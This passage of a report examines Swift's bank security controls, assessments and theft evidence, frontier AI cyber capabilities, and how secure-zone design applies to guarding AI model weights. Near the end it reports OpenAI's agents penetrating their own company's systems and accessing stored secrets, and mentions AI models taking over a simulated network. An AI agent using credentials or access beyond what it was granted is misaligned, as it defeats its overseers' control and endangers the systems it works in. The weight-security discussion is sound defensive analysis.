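Next she compares the accounts in the zone with the approved list of 16 people and with HR's staff list. Any account that doesn't belong to a person must belong to a piece of software, with a named employee responsible for it. At a large bank, comparing the complete lists by computer is less work than checking a sample. It also finds more. If there were 200 accounts and two belonged to people who had left, a random sample of 25 would miss both about 77% of the time, whereas the full comparison would find both.

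So far she has only read settings. To test whether they work, she asks the bank to create a test account in the corporate directory, put it in the same groups as an approver and try to log in to the jump server with it. The attempt has to come from one of the eight PCs that the firewall lets through, because the firewall would block any other PC and she would learn nothing about the directory. She can also have the bank reset an operator's corporate password and try the new one in the zone, where it should fail.

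The bank's twice-yearly emergency drill also provides some evidence, since it proves that staff can work without the corporate directory. The assessor still needs to test for herself whether the zone would reject a corporate account when the network is connected, because the drill does not prove that.

The assessor leaves the interviews until last, when she knows enough to ask about particular events. She asks the operating-system administrator what he did the last time a server failed at night, and the security officer how she handled the last lost token. If the administrator answers that he connected from home with the IT department's remote-support tool, the assessor has found a way in that wasn't in any of the documents. She then looks for that session in the logs.

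An assessor can do much of the assessment remotely. When SISA, a security company, can't visit, it uses video walkthroughs, document reviews and extracts from systems. These methods work well for checking system settings, but less well for finding things people would rather not show on camera, such as a password on a note under the keyboard.

### An assessment and an audit

Swift asks for an assessment, which it describes as cheaper and quicker than a full audit. According to BDO, an audit verifies that controls operated effectively over a past period, while an assessment is a higher-level review without strict rules for testing and reporting.

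The difference matters most for controls that depend on people doing something all year, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave.

| Evidence about leavers' accounts | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A written procedure | The bank has a design | Nobody follows it |
| Today's list of accounts | The bank has put the design in place | Staff removed old accounts just before the visit |
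| The closing date of every leaver's account over the past year | The design has worked over time | The HR list or the logs are incomplete |

Swift wants the assessor to confirm that the declared compliance reflects the bank's actual design and implementation, so a written procedure is not enough. Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022) also called for a review of how well the controls work. An auditor would test a whole year of departures, but an assessor can meet these requirements without doing so. The example bank has only 16 people in the zone, so it could add that test with an hour's work.

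### What first assessments find

Bedborough's *Swift CSP attestation*, an article from the software company Finastra, reports that 80% of large financial institutions fail their initial assessments. The figure comes from Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* and covers only the institutions that Deloitte assessed. Deloitte carried out more than 200 assessments in 2025 but does not say how many were of large institutions.

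Its wording is also ambiguous. In the body of the article, Deloitte writes that 80% "weren't compliant with any assessed controls", which would mean they failed every one. Deloitte more likely meant that they failed at least one, since few large banks would lack everything from passwords to security updates. After the institutions made repairs and Deloitte reassessed them, the figure fell to 10%.

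Deloitte sells help with compliance, so it benefits from reporting an alarming number. Even so, the fall from 80% to 10% suggests that its assessors found real gaps and that most clients could close them in time. New rules can't explain many of the gaps, because v2025 added no mandatory controls. Deloitte attributes the gaps to changes in the institutions' own infrastructure as well as in the requirements. If that is right, many of these institutions had been out of compliance for part of the year without knowing it.

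### What happens to a bank that does not comply

Swift's current rules reserve the right to report a user for any of these failures:

- It has no valid attestation, or has let its attestation expire.
- It does not comply with the mandatory controls.
- It has not had an independent assessment.
- It connects through a service provider that does not comply.
- It has not completed an external assessment that Swift ordered.

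The bank's supervisor can see these failures in a dedicated application, which Swift updates in real time. Some companies on the network have no financial supervisor. Swift's *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information*, from the programme's early days, provided for reporting such companies to the counterparties they exchange messages with.

Swift's published list of consequences does not include disconnection, which is consistent with BDO's advice to its clients. Failing to file an attestation is a separate breach of the bank's contract with Swift. New users can't go live until they have attested, which is the closest thing to exclusion.

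This restraint is reasonable because cutting off a bank would stop its customers' genuine payments, and the threat of it would give a struggling bank a strong motive to falsely claim compliance. But the restraint also lets a poorly protected bank keep sending orders that other banks will act on. Any pressure to improve has to come from those banks and from supervisors.

Deloitte reports that counterparties can see whether a bank has published an attestation and can request access to the details. BDO goes further and tells clients that counterparties will see a non-compliant status. Swift's rules do not oblige a correspondent bank to look at this information, but one that learns of a problem can ask questions, lower the daily limit on the account or hold large payments for a telephone check.

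The National Bank of Belgium, which leads the oversight of Swift on behalf of a group of central banks, reported in *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) that supervisors, too, had used the attestation data less than expected. Swift had found it hard to identify the right authorities and connect them to the system, partly because several supervisors may share responsibility for one country. The overseers were pressing for improvement, so this may have improved since.

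### The attestation figures since 2017

At first, banks assessed themselves. By 31 December 2017, 89% of Swift's customers had attested, and they accounted for over 99% of messages on FIN, its core messaging service. Swift called this an excellent response. Attesting only meant declaring a level of compliance, so a bank that admitted to missing half the controls counted towards the 89%. Swift did not require full compliance until the end of 2018.

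Swift has required banks to have an independent assessment since 2021. Banks can still assess themselves, but Swift then counts them as non-compliant, however good their controls are.

| End of year | Customers with an attestation | Attestations with an independent assessment | Customers claiming every mandatory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Not yet required | Not given |
| 2021 | 89% | Over 94% | Not given |
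| 2023 | 86% | 93% | 84%, base unclear |
| 2024 | 94% | 91% | Not given |

The 2023 row comes from the National Bank of Belgium and the 2024 row from Swift's *Annual review 2024*. The share of all customers with an independently assessed attestation, found by multiplying the first two percentages, was about 84% in 2021, 80% in 2023 and 86% in 2024. The rise in attestations between 2023 and 2024 slightly overstates the progress, because a smaller proportion of them were independently assessed in 2024. If the 2024 percentages apply to all of the roughly 11,500 institutions on the network, about 1,700 had either no valid attestation or one that was not independently assessed.

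If the 84% figure for full compliance in 2023 is a share of all customers, nearly everyone who attested claimed to meet every mandatory control. If it is a share of those who attested, only about 72% of all customers made that claim. Either way, the figure is based on customers' claims, though by then an assessor had checked most of them.

Swift often adds that the customers who attest send over 99% of its traffic. That is more reassuring about everyday business than about theft, because a thief needs a bank with poor defences and a large balance abroad, and such a bank may send very few messages.

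A better measure would be how often a closer check finds a bank's claim to be wrong. The National Bank of Belgium says Swift sends the overseers quality-assurance reports, but neither the National Bank's report nor Swift's annual review gives the results.

### Weak points and Swift's answers

The bank chooses its assessor, who is either an outside firm it pays or one of its own employees. According to the National Bank of Belgium, about half of the independently assessed users in 2023 used internal assessors. An outside firm that fails a client may lose next year's contract, and an internal assessor who fails a colleague still has to work with him. Even an honest assessor may therefore give the bank the benefit of the doubt on a question of judgement.

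Swift's strongest check is the external assessment that it orders itself. Deloitte explains that Swift picks some users at random each year and is more likely to pick those it considers high-risk, such as users that do not comply. The assessment must cover every mandatory control that applies to the user, who must complete it by 31 December of the year Swift requests it. It may overturn an internal auditor's lenient finding. But the user still seems to choose the outside firm, since Swift directs users to the same pool of external assessors whether or not it ordered the assessment.

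The prospect of selection deters a careless bank more if Swift selects more users, but Deloitte does not report how many it selects. If Swift picked 5% at random each year, a bank would have a 40% chance of being selected at least once in ten years. Random selection could also show how reliable attestations are. If outside assessors examined 200 randomly chosen users and found that 30 had wrongly claimed full compliance, then probably between 10% and 20% of all users had done the same.

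Swift's other response was to start certifying assessors in mid-2023. Candidates must pass an exam, and Swift monitors the work of those it certifies and lists the external ones in a directory. The National Bank of Belgium attributed the scheme to uneven quality among assessors and to complaints that assessments grew in scope and ran over budget. Standard templates and estimates of effort address both problems, though an assessor who keeps strictly to a template is less likely to ask about the remote-support tool. Certification remains optional, and it tests assessors' knowledge but not their willingness to disappoint a client.

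Her willingness matters more because the guidelines are flexible. Suppose a bank keeps a shared directory and argues that close monitoring makes it an equivalent alternative. One assessor might accept this and another might reject it, and both could fill in the same template correctly. SISA's reports explain how the assessor reached each conclusion, so a later reader can at least disagree.

An error in scope can do more damage than a lenient judgement, because nobody tests what the bank has left out. If a firm wrongly declares itself type B, the assessment omits the secure zone, and the assessor may correctly find that the firm meets every remaining control. BDO notes that an assessment puts less emphasis on scoping than an audit does, and advises banks to agree the scope with their assessor. Agreeing the scope gives little protection if both work from the bank's own list of systems. The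 assessor could instead choose one of the previous day's payments, trace every machine it passed through and ask who can administer each one.

The findings also go out of date. If the example bank had a full assessment in July 2025, relied on it in 2026 and had the next one in December 2027, 29 months would pass between tests of its directory. The bank may rely on an earlier assessment only if nothing significant has changed, but an administrator can add a trust between two directories in a few minutes and may not consider it significant. The bank can find such changes sooner by running the assessor's checks on trusts and accounts every night from inside the zone, and alerting someone other than the administrators when the result differs from the day before.

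## Whether the controls have stopped thefts

Swift reported that by early 2019 banks and security companies were catching many attacks on its users, often before any money moved. It is much less clear whether the secure zone was responsible. The most detailed evidence comes from Swift's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019), which covers the attacks its investigators examined in 2018 and early 2019. Swift did not report the victims' names, the number of incidents, the total losses or which victims had attested, so outsiders can't use its findings to work out how often thieves rob banks with the controls and banks without them.

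Treasury News Network's *SWIFT report shows new modus operandi in cyberfraud* reported Swift's claim that its standards, tools and sharing of intelligence "are paying off". Swift had reason to present the results favourably, because it runs the CSP and offers the two fraud-detection products it recommends to readers. The evidence is fairly good for the tools and the sharing of intelligence, but weaker for the standards.

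### The attacks Swift investigated

In most cases, the intruders had taken over staff workstations but had not yet got into the bank's payment systems. Swift credited its closer work with anti-virus companies and incident-response teams for finding them at that stage. In fewer cases, the thieves sent false payment orders, and banks further along the payment chain stopped many of those orders.

All the targets were smaller banks, measured by their number of daily cross-border payments. Most were in countries with a high corruption risk, in Africa, Central Asia, East and South-East Asia and Latin America. The thieves had also changed their methods since the Bangladesh Bank theft.

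| | Earlier pattern | Pattern by early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each false payment | $10 million or more, until early 2018 | $250,000 to $2 million on average |
| Time of sending | The evening before several non-working days, at Bangladesh Bank | Often working hours on a business day |
| Time until the thieves had the cash | Days, at Bangladesh Bank | Hours |

In the latest incidents, the thieves sent about ten payments within two hours. At the average payment sizes in the table, that is $2.5 million to $20 million per incident. This is far less than the $951 million ordered from Bangladesh Bank's account, but it could still cripple a small bank.

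Swift's chart of sending times covers roughly 130 false payments. If each break-in involved ten payments, the total would represent about a dozen break-ins, although the earlier ones may have involved more or fewer. About half of the payments were sent in two hours of the day, and a few large break-ins could have produced that peak.

The same caution applies to Swift's other percentages. For example, 83% of the false payments went to accounts in East and South-East Asia. This figure counts an attack with ten payments ten times, and thieves usually sent most of the payments in one attack to the same country, so the share of attacks that used accounts in the region could be quite different.

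### Payments typed in at the operators' screens

In the vast majority of cases, the thieves entered the false payments through the messaging interface's screens. They were therefore acting as operators, as at Bangladesh Bank, and must have had either working logins or control of a session an operator had opened.

This part of Swift's evidence bears most directly on operator credentials. It supports working to protect them, because thieves still relied on them two years after the theft in Dhaka. But Swift did not publish how the thieves got the logins. They may have taken them from a corporate directory, recorded them as staff typed, or waited for someone to log in. A separate directory would have helped in the first case but not necessarily in the others.

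The finding also suggests that few thieves in early 2019 used the back-office links that have recently drawn attention. Either the operators' screens were still easy enough to reach at the banks the thieves chose, or the thieves had not yet learned to imitate the back-office systems.

Many of the victims may not have had a secure zone, so these thefts are not evidence that the zone failed. Swift did not require full compliance with the mandatory controls until the end of 2018, and most of its observations come from the 15 months before April 2019. A bank robbed in the middle of 2018 could have been on schedule and still not have finished its zone. For the same reason, Swift can't credit the zone with stopping every attack that got no further than a workstation in that period.

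Payments typed in at the screens have no matching entry in a bank's accounting system, so the bank can catch them by comparing its own records with a statement from the bank that holds its account.

That comparison can also catch dishonest employees, whom a secure zone does little to stop. Suppose an employee who enters payments at the example bank colludes with one who approves them. Both log in from the right machines with their own passwords and tokens. The firewall, the separate directory and the multi-factor server all work as designed, and the fraudulent payment goes out. The next morning, a colleague outside the payments team finds that the correspondent's statement lists a transfer missing from the accounting system.

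Even this check can miss fraudulent guarantees. Banks also use Swift messages to guarantee other people's debts, and no money leaves the bank until a guarantee falls due. Two colluding employees could send guarantees that nobody has recorded in the accounts, and a comparison of payments would not reveal them for months or years. In 2019, Swift's Daily Validation Report, which lets a bank check its activity against Swift's own record, covered five types of payment message but not guarantees. To catch this fraud, a bank has to reconcile every kind of message that can commit it to pay.

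### Tests of the zone itself

The most direct way to test a secure zone is to have someone attack it. A bank could use a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. The bank would give the tester control of an office PC and an administrator's account in the corporate directory, and the tester would then try to send a payment from a replica of the live system. A bank that has met the objective of control 1.1 should withstand this attack.

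The v2020 framework already included penetration testing, but only as an advisory control (7.3A). According to Simonnet, it called for tests of the hardware, software and network in either the live environment or a replica. He warned that testers can't give reliable assurance about the zone's security without access to it, and that banks often ask for such access unexpectedly, when they need a test urgently and have no procedure for it.

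Simonnet's experience suggests that some banks had never had their zones properly tested, but not how many of those zones would have failed. He did not publish what his tests found inside the zones, how many banks he visited or how he chose them, and his employer sells this kind of test.

Compliance assessments are a poor measure of whether the controls stop thefts. Deloitte found that 80% of large institutions failed their first assessment in 2025, but that is weak evidence of how many a thief could have robbed. An institution can fail because it installed a software update late, even though its zone would have kept an intruder out, or pass because the assessor missed a forgotten route into the zone that an attacker could still find.

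### Why thefts might have fallen

Thefts may not have fallen. Swift documented a drop in the average size of a false payment and reported that it was finding attacks earlier. Total losses could still have risen if thieves attacked more banks. If losses did fall, some of the possible reasons have nothing to do with the secure zone.

Separation would explain why so many intruders got no further than the workstations, but so would early detection. Thieves often spend weeks or months studying a bank before they strike, so an investigator who finds them early will usually find them on workstations, even if nothing blocks them from going further. Swift also began to search harder for break-ins in 2018. More searching finds more break-ins at an early stage, which raises the share of attacks caught early even if thieves succeed as often as before.

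The evidence for better payment checks is stronger. Other banks stopped many of the false orders after the victims had sent them, when the victims' secure zones could no longer help. Thieves also cut the size of their payments, presumably to avoid fraud detection, as Swift suggests. Another possible reason is that small banks keep less money abroad.

The false payments still differed from the victims' usual payments. Swift calls the combination of sending bank, receiving bank and beneficiary's bank a payment corridor. The vast majority of the false payments used a corridor that the victim had not used in the previous 24 months. When thieves did use an existing corridor, their payments were usually much larger than the average payment in that corridor.

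At the example bank, a thief could send eight payments of $250,000 on a normal day without triggering the telephone check or exceeding the daily ceiling. A rule that holds the first payment on any new corridor would probably stop all eight, unless the thief had studied the bank's records and chosen a receiving account at a bank that the example bank already pays through the same correspondent.

Swift's Payment Controls Service can apply such rules before a message leaves. The service had only recently launched when Swift described the improvement in April 2019, so it can't explain much of that improvement. Swift has since led experiments in which banks in different countries use AI to detect fraud together, though a participant from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo called the experiments preliminary.

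The effect of faster recall is harder to judge. Swift urged its users to learn its Stop and Recall facility, which lets a bank ask the others in the chain to halt a payment, but it gave no figures for the money recovered. The thieves had also become faster. If they can withdraw the money within hours, a bank that compares its records each morning may discover the theft too late, so it has to compare them several times a day to recall the money. Swift described end-of-day checks with its Daily Validation Report as "invaluable" in preventing losses, which is plausible for a slow theft like the one at Bangladesh Bank but less so for the fast ones that Swift describes in the same publication.

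Criminals may also have switched to stealing cryptocurrency. No correspondent bank can hold or recall a cryptocurrency transfer, so a group able to rob either a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange might well choose the exchange. Thefts would then fall even at banks that had done nothing to protect themselves. Swift's figures can't show whether this has happened, because they cover only attacks on Swift's own users.

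Finally, banks may report thefts less often. A loss of $81 million from a central bank is almost impossible to hide, but a commercial bank that loses $1 million can absorb the loss and avoid publicity. This becomes easier as thieves take smaller amounts. Swift can investigate only the incidents that its users, partners or staff notice.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so better data could in principle distinguish them.

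| Explanation | What should change | What should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Fewer intruders get from office PCs to the Swift systems | The number of break-ins at office PCs |
| Better payment checks | Banks stop a larger share of false payments | The number of intruders who reach the Swift systems |
| Faster recall | Victims get back more of the money that has already left | The share of false payments stopped on the way |
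| A move to cryptocurrency | Thieves break into fewer banks of every kind | The share of intruders who get from office PCs to the Swift systems |
| Under-reporting | Fewer thefts become public | The number of false payments in other banks' records |

Comparing thefts at banks that claim full compliance with thefts at banks that do not would be misleading. A bank that has built a good secure zone probably also trains its staff, checks its payments and has more money for security, so nobody could tell which of these kept the thieves out. Size matters too, since all the targets that Swift described were smaller banks.

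Swift's timetable allows a fairer test. Swift first required secure zones from users with their own Swift software, and only from v2023 did it require them from type A4 users, who have a customer connector instead. If separation works, thefts through customer connectors should have fallen after 2023 compared with thefts from the first group, whereas a shift to cryptocurrency should have reduced both. The comparison would be imperfect because Swift had extended fourteen other controls to the connectors a year earlier, but it would not depend on which banks chose to be careful.

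There would be too few thefts to get an answer quickly. Suppose the two groups were the same size and started with equal risk, and the secure zone halved the risk for one of them. It would take about 70 thefts to have a good chance of telling the effect from luck. At a rate of a dozen thefts in 15 months, that would take about seven years, and the thieves' methods would change in that time.

Studying break-ins would answer the question sooner than studying thefts, because there are more of them. For every case in which intruders controlled a bank's office PCs, investigators could record whether they reached the messaging interface. They could then compare banks that checked operator logins inside the zone with banks that relied on the corporate directory to check them. They would also need to record how long each intruder had been inside before discovery, since one found on the first day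 has had no time to try to reach the interface.

Swift is best placed to make this comparison because it investigates incidents and holds the attestations, but its 2019 report did not include such a comparison. Swift would have to ask the banks about their directories, since an attestation does not have to show which design a bank uses. It could publish the result without naming any of the banks.

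### Cheaper attacks in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and write programs to exploit them, and released it only to selected partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks with similar abilities. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) examined what such models mean for banks and payment systems. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but wrote in their own names.

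They drew on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute gave each model ten attempts, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 each took over the whole network in some of them.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos and about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5. They put the price of the tokens at $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, but reported no full takeover by those models.

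Even at the higher price of $10,000 per attempt, a thief who takes $2.5 million when he succeeds would cover his computing bill with one success in 250 attempts. He would still need bank accounts to receive the money and people to withdraw it. Swift considers these accounts critical to the thieves, and a model that finds software flaws does not provide them. AI may therefore increase break-ins much more than completed thefts, at least while laundering accounts remain scarce.

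The secure zone is designed on the assumption that intruders may take over the office network. That design still makes sense if takeovers become easier, but banks then depend on the zone more. Suppose intruders take over the example bank's office network once in 50 years, and its zone stops nine out of ten of them. The bank then loses control of its payment systems about once in 500 years. If intruders take over the office network every five years, the bank loses control of those systems about once in 50 years.

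Software flaws in the firewall and jump server may also weaken the zone. An operator's separate password does not help if an intruder can exploit a flaw in the jump server without logging in. A bank can limit this danger by installing security updates quickly and by exposing few services to the office network, which leaves the intruder less software to attack.

Updates are already arriving faster. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the monthly number of security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos. Across all software, reports of critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. AI is not the only possible cause, because more people and companies now look for flaws. Once a system is updated, thieves can no longer use the fixed flaws against it. A bank that installs fixes slowly benefits less, and a published fix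 can show attackers where the flaw was.

Switzerland's National Cybersecurity Centre told Swissinfo (*Swiss bankers wary, but not spooked by Mythos AI threat*) that marketing had influenced some of the more dramatic descriptions of the AI model Mythos. It expected AI mostly to speed up existing threats and to let less well-equipped attackers carry out complex attacks. The Swiss financial regulator was more concerned about one scenario, in which anyone could use such a model immediately and attackers exploited unknown flaws in almost all software at once. However, it did not expect such a release.

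Records of real attacks can't yet settle the matter because, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out, attackers do not report which tools they used. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), by the ESRB, the European Union's body for monitoring financial risk, also found limited data on how frontier AI models perform outside tests. But the data it had consistently indicated that the models can find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious.

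### How Swift and the authorities responded

Swift has published little about its own plans. When it appointed Michael Manos as chief information officer in June 2026, Swift (2026) announced that he would oversee "its response to frontier AI", but did not describe that response. Swift was no more specific in the programme for Sibos, its annual conference, which listed a session on how the CSP was evolving to "address emerging risks".

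According to BDO, the plan includes assessing new risks, fixing weaknesses faster and exploring the use of AI for defence, as well as the "assumed breach" approach. For users, it means applying the existing controls more urgently, not adopting new ones.

Timing partly explains the lack of new controls. Swift published v2026 in July 2025, nine months before the announcement of Mythos. It could have issued an emergency version, but v2027, due in July 2026, was its first regular opportunity to respond. The existing controls also cover much of what is needed, since a bank has to isolate its payment systems and install updates whether a person or an AI model finds the flaws. But the requirements were written for slower attackers, and their deadlines may be too long.

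Financial authorities mostly gave similar advice. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had jointly warned that firms which had underinvested in security would be more exposed as AI models improved. Their priorities included governance and the handling of software flaws. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reported that Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had written to G20 finance ministers calling on governments and institutions to strengthen their defences.

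Aldasoro and colleagues add an argument for acting together. When many banks run the same software, a bank that finds and reports a flaw protects all the others but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each bank is likely to search less than would be best for the group. This argument fits Swift well, because thousands of its users run the same few messaging interfaces. Swift could use the new models to search its own products for flaws and send every user the fix, which would do more than asking each bank to search alone. Aldasoro and colleagues also want defenders to get access to the most capable models before attackers do.

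In India, government agencies and the security company SISA went further and urged banks to replace periodic checks with continuous ones, Financial Express reported in *AI gives hackers ‘machine speed’ attack capability, faster than banks can respond*. SISA sells security services, so it has a financial interest in continuous checks. But its advice addresses a real weakness in the CSP, because a bank can leave an urgent fix uninstalled for months between assessments.

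## Applying the design to access to model weights

A developer of advanced AI models can protect them with the same basic design that a bank uses, a separate zone with its own logins and restricted entry. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer won't notice anything missing and can't try to recall the copy as a bank can try to recall a transfer. The developer therefore depends more than a bank does on stopping the theft before it is complete.

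### What model weights are and what has to reach them

Training adjusts a model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want them. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of data and computing, at a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's lead author, added that the developer can't monitor a copy run by someone else, and that further training can remove the model's guardrails.

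Far more people and programs work with a model than with a bank's Swift server.

| Who or what | Use of the weights | Need to take a copy out of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | Read and rewrite them constantly, and save checkpoints from which to restart | None |
| Serving systems | Load them once, then answer users' requests | None, though each serving site needs its own copy |
| Researchers | Retrain the model, test it and study its inner workings | Rare |
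| Automated agents | Write and run experiments | None |
| Administrators and cloud partners | Keep the machines running | None |
| Customers who run the model on their own premises | Load and run it | Unavoidable |

The last column builds on RAND's observation that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights. For example, a researcher who wants to know how the model answers a question needs only the answer.

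Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Swift's controls and the protection of weights, so the comparison here is an inference from the documents on each. Writers on AI security have, however, looked to other industries. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish) draws on nuclear energy and construction, and a later RAND report examines seven US compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

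### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand. The table lists the measures most relevant to access.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Measures that bear on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, multi-factor authentication, access logs |
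| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
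| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

RAND offers these lists as benchmarks, not as a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

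Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so even the highest includes single sign-on. A developer can still keep a separate directory by running a second single sign-on system for the zone alone. The requirement for independent layers suggests doing so, because if access to both the network and the weight store depends on the corporate directory, an intruder who controls that directory gets through both layers at once.

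Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, renamed the security levels "weight security levels" and added a parallel scale for the methods and know-how behind the models. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of requirements for the highest level, which they want developers to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. They put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. This is the published design most similar to Swift's secure zone. The draft is deliberately incomplete, and its section on identification and authentication covers AI chips but not staff.

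### What developers have disclosed

Developers publish much less about their security than Swift publishes about its rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of the task force behind the SL5 draft estimated that most leading developers had just finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that no developer states its level publicly.

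The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This resembles a bank's rule that one person enters a payment and another approves it, except that the bank's approver sees the exact payment, while Anthropic's approver grants a period of access. An intruder who has taken over the first person's computer may be able to use that period for another purpose.

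Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. In 2025 it called this control preliminary and expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy a model before anyone noticed. Its shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, singles out the limits, among more than 100 controls, as more specific to weights than the others.

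In its account, Anthropic lists single sign-on, hardware keys and access based on job roles, but doesn't mention a separate directory of user identities for the systems that hold the weights. It may have one, since companies often keep such details private. A separate directory matters because an intruder who controlled a shared identity provider might be able to pose as both the requester and the approver.

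Evidence on other developers is thinner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's promise, based on RAND's recommendations, to adopt strong authentication and restrict access to its models' parameters. The promise takes effect only if the provider finds that its models have become proficient at specified dangerous tasks. The reviewers gave the provider no credit for measurable security thresholds because it had set none. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that leading companies' security has fallen behind the capabilities of the models they use internally.

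The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, and Volkov and colleagues discuss leaks from Meta and Mistral. These accounts are compatible if theft means a break-in and excludes leaks by people who had received the file legitimately. The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of safety than a similar record would be for banks, because a developer may never find out that its model has been copied.

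### Translating the design

Suppose a developer has 300 researchers and needs to protect one model with 1.05 trillion weights. It trains the model at one site and serves it to customers from two others.

The developer starts by listing every copy of the weights, including the finished model, checkpoints, versions retrained for particular purposes, compressed versions for cheaper serving, backups, and files left on the disks of serving machines. RAND warns that a single less secure copy is enough for a thief, however well the developer guards the rest. Swift's rule for test systems also applies here, so the developer can leave a research cluster outside the zone only if nobody can load the protected weights on it. Deleting copies that no one needs is probably the developer's cheapest security measure.

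The next step is to set up a zone at each site. A zone contains the stored weights, the AI chips that load them, the server that holds the encryption keys and the scheduler that decides which jobs run. Like a bank's messaging interface, the scheduler belongs inside the zone, because whoever controls it can start a job that reads the weights. Separating training from serving helps because a training zone needs to send out very little, while a serving zone has to answer customers all day.

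Swift lets machines inside a zone communicate freely, which is tolerable with the example bank's seven servers. A training zone may contain thousands of machines, and an intruder on any of them could reach all the others. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each AI chip to prove its identity with a key built into the hardware before another chip will exchange data with it. The chips also encrypt what they send each other and stop the computers they are plugged into from reading their memory.

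The developer then gives the zones their own authentication service. For people, this can be a small directory like the example bank's, with security keys that an administrator hands over in person. But most accounts belong to programs. A server inside the zone can give each job a certificate that expires when the job ends, so there are few permanent passwords to steal.

The people who approve software for the zone also need protected logins, and a developer could easily overlook them because they work outside it. Under the SL5 draft, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. An intruder who gets his own program signed doesn't have to log in to the enclave, because the developer will install the program for him. If the signers use corporate accounts, an intruder who controls the corporate directory could reach the weights this way.

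To restrict the way in, the developer can offer three routes:

- All 300 researchers can send the model questions through an interface that returns only its answers.
- Researchers who need to retrain or study the model can submit jobs that use signed programs.
- Eight administrators can log in to the machines themselves, from dedicated PCs and for a limited time, after a second administrator has approved the session.

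Automated agents should have their own accounts, with fewer rights than the researchers who start them. An agent that inherits a researcher's login can do everything the researcher can, much faster and at any hour. An agent should also not count as one of the two people who approve access. Agents have already gained access to credentials. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had penetrated the company's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Thiergart and colleagues keep experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges.

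Finally, the developer separates the supporting services. Its scanners, backups and update tools pose the same problems as a bank's, and it has two further problems. AI software depends on many outside libraries that change often, so the zone has to take in far more new code than a bank's does. The developer also rents some of its machines from cloud companies, whose staff administer them. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person and approval for access to model deployments.

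The developer can test the result much as a bank would, by giving a tester an administrator's account in the corporate directory and asking her to get a dummy file the size of the model out of the zone. RAND includes both manual and automated attempts of this kind in SL4.

### Guarding a secret instead of a payment

Several of the defences that help a bank do much less to keep model weights secret, which is a developer's main concern. A bank is mainly concerned that its payment orders are genuine. A thief who reads yesterday's orders may learn something useful, but he hasn't stolen any money by reading them.

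Reconciliation has no direct equivalent for model weights, because copying them changes neither the model nor any balance. The nearest equivalent is to compare the amount of data that left the zone with the amount that the approved work should have produced. This works only if the developer can predict the expected amount fairly well.

A developer cannot recall stolen weights as a bank can try to recall a payment. No institution stands between the developer and the thief's computer, as other banks did between Bangladesh Bank and the thieves. Once the thief has a copy, he can make more. A court might order him to delete the weights, but nobody could be sure that he had deleted every copy.

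The thief also has less to arrange afterwards, because he has no money to launder and needs only AI chips. The example model would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which is expensive for an individual but not for a company or a state.

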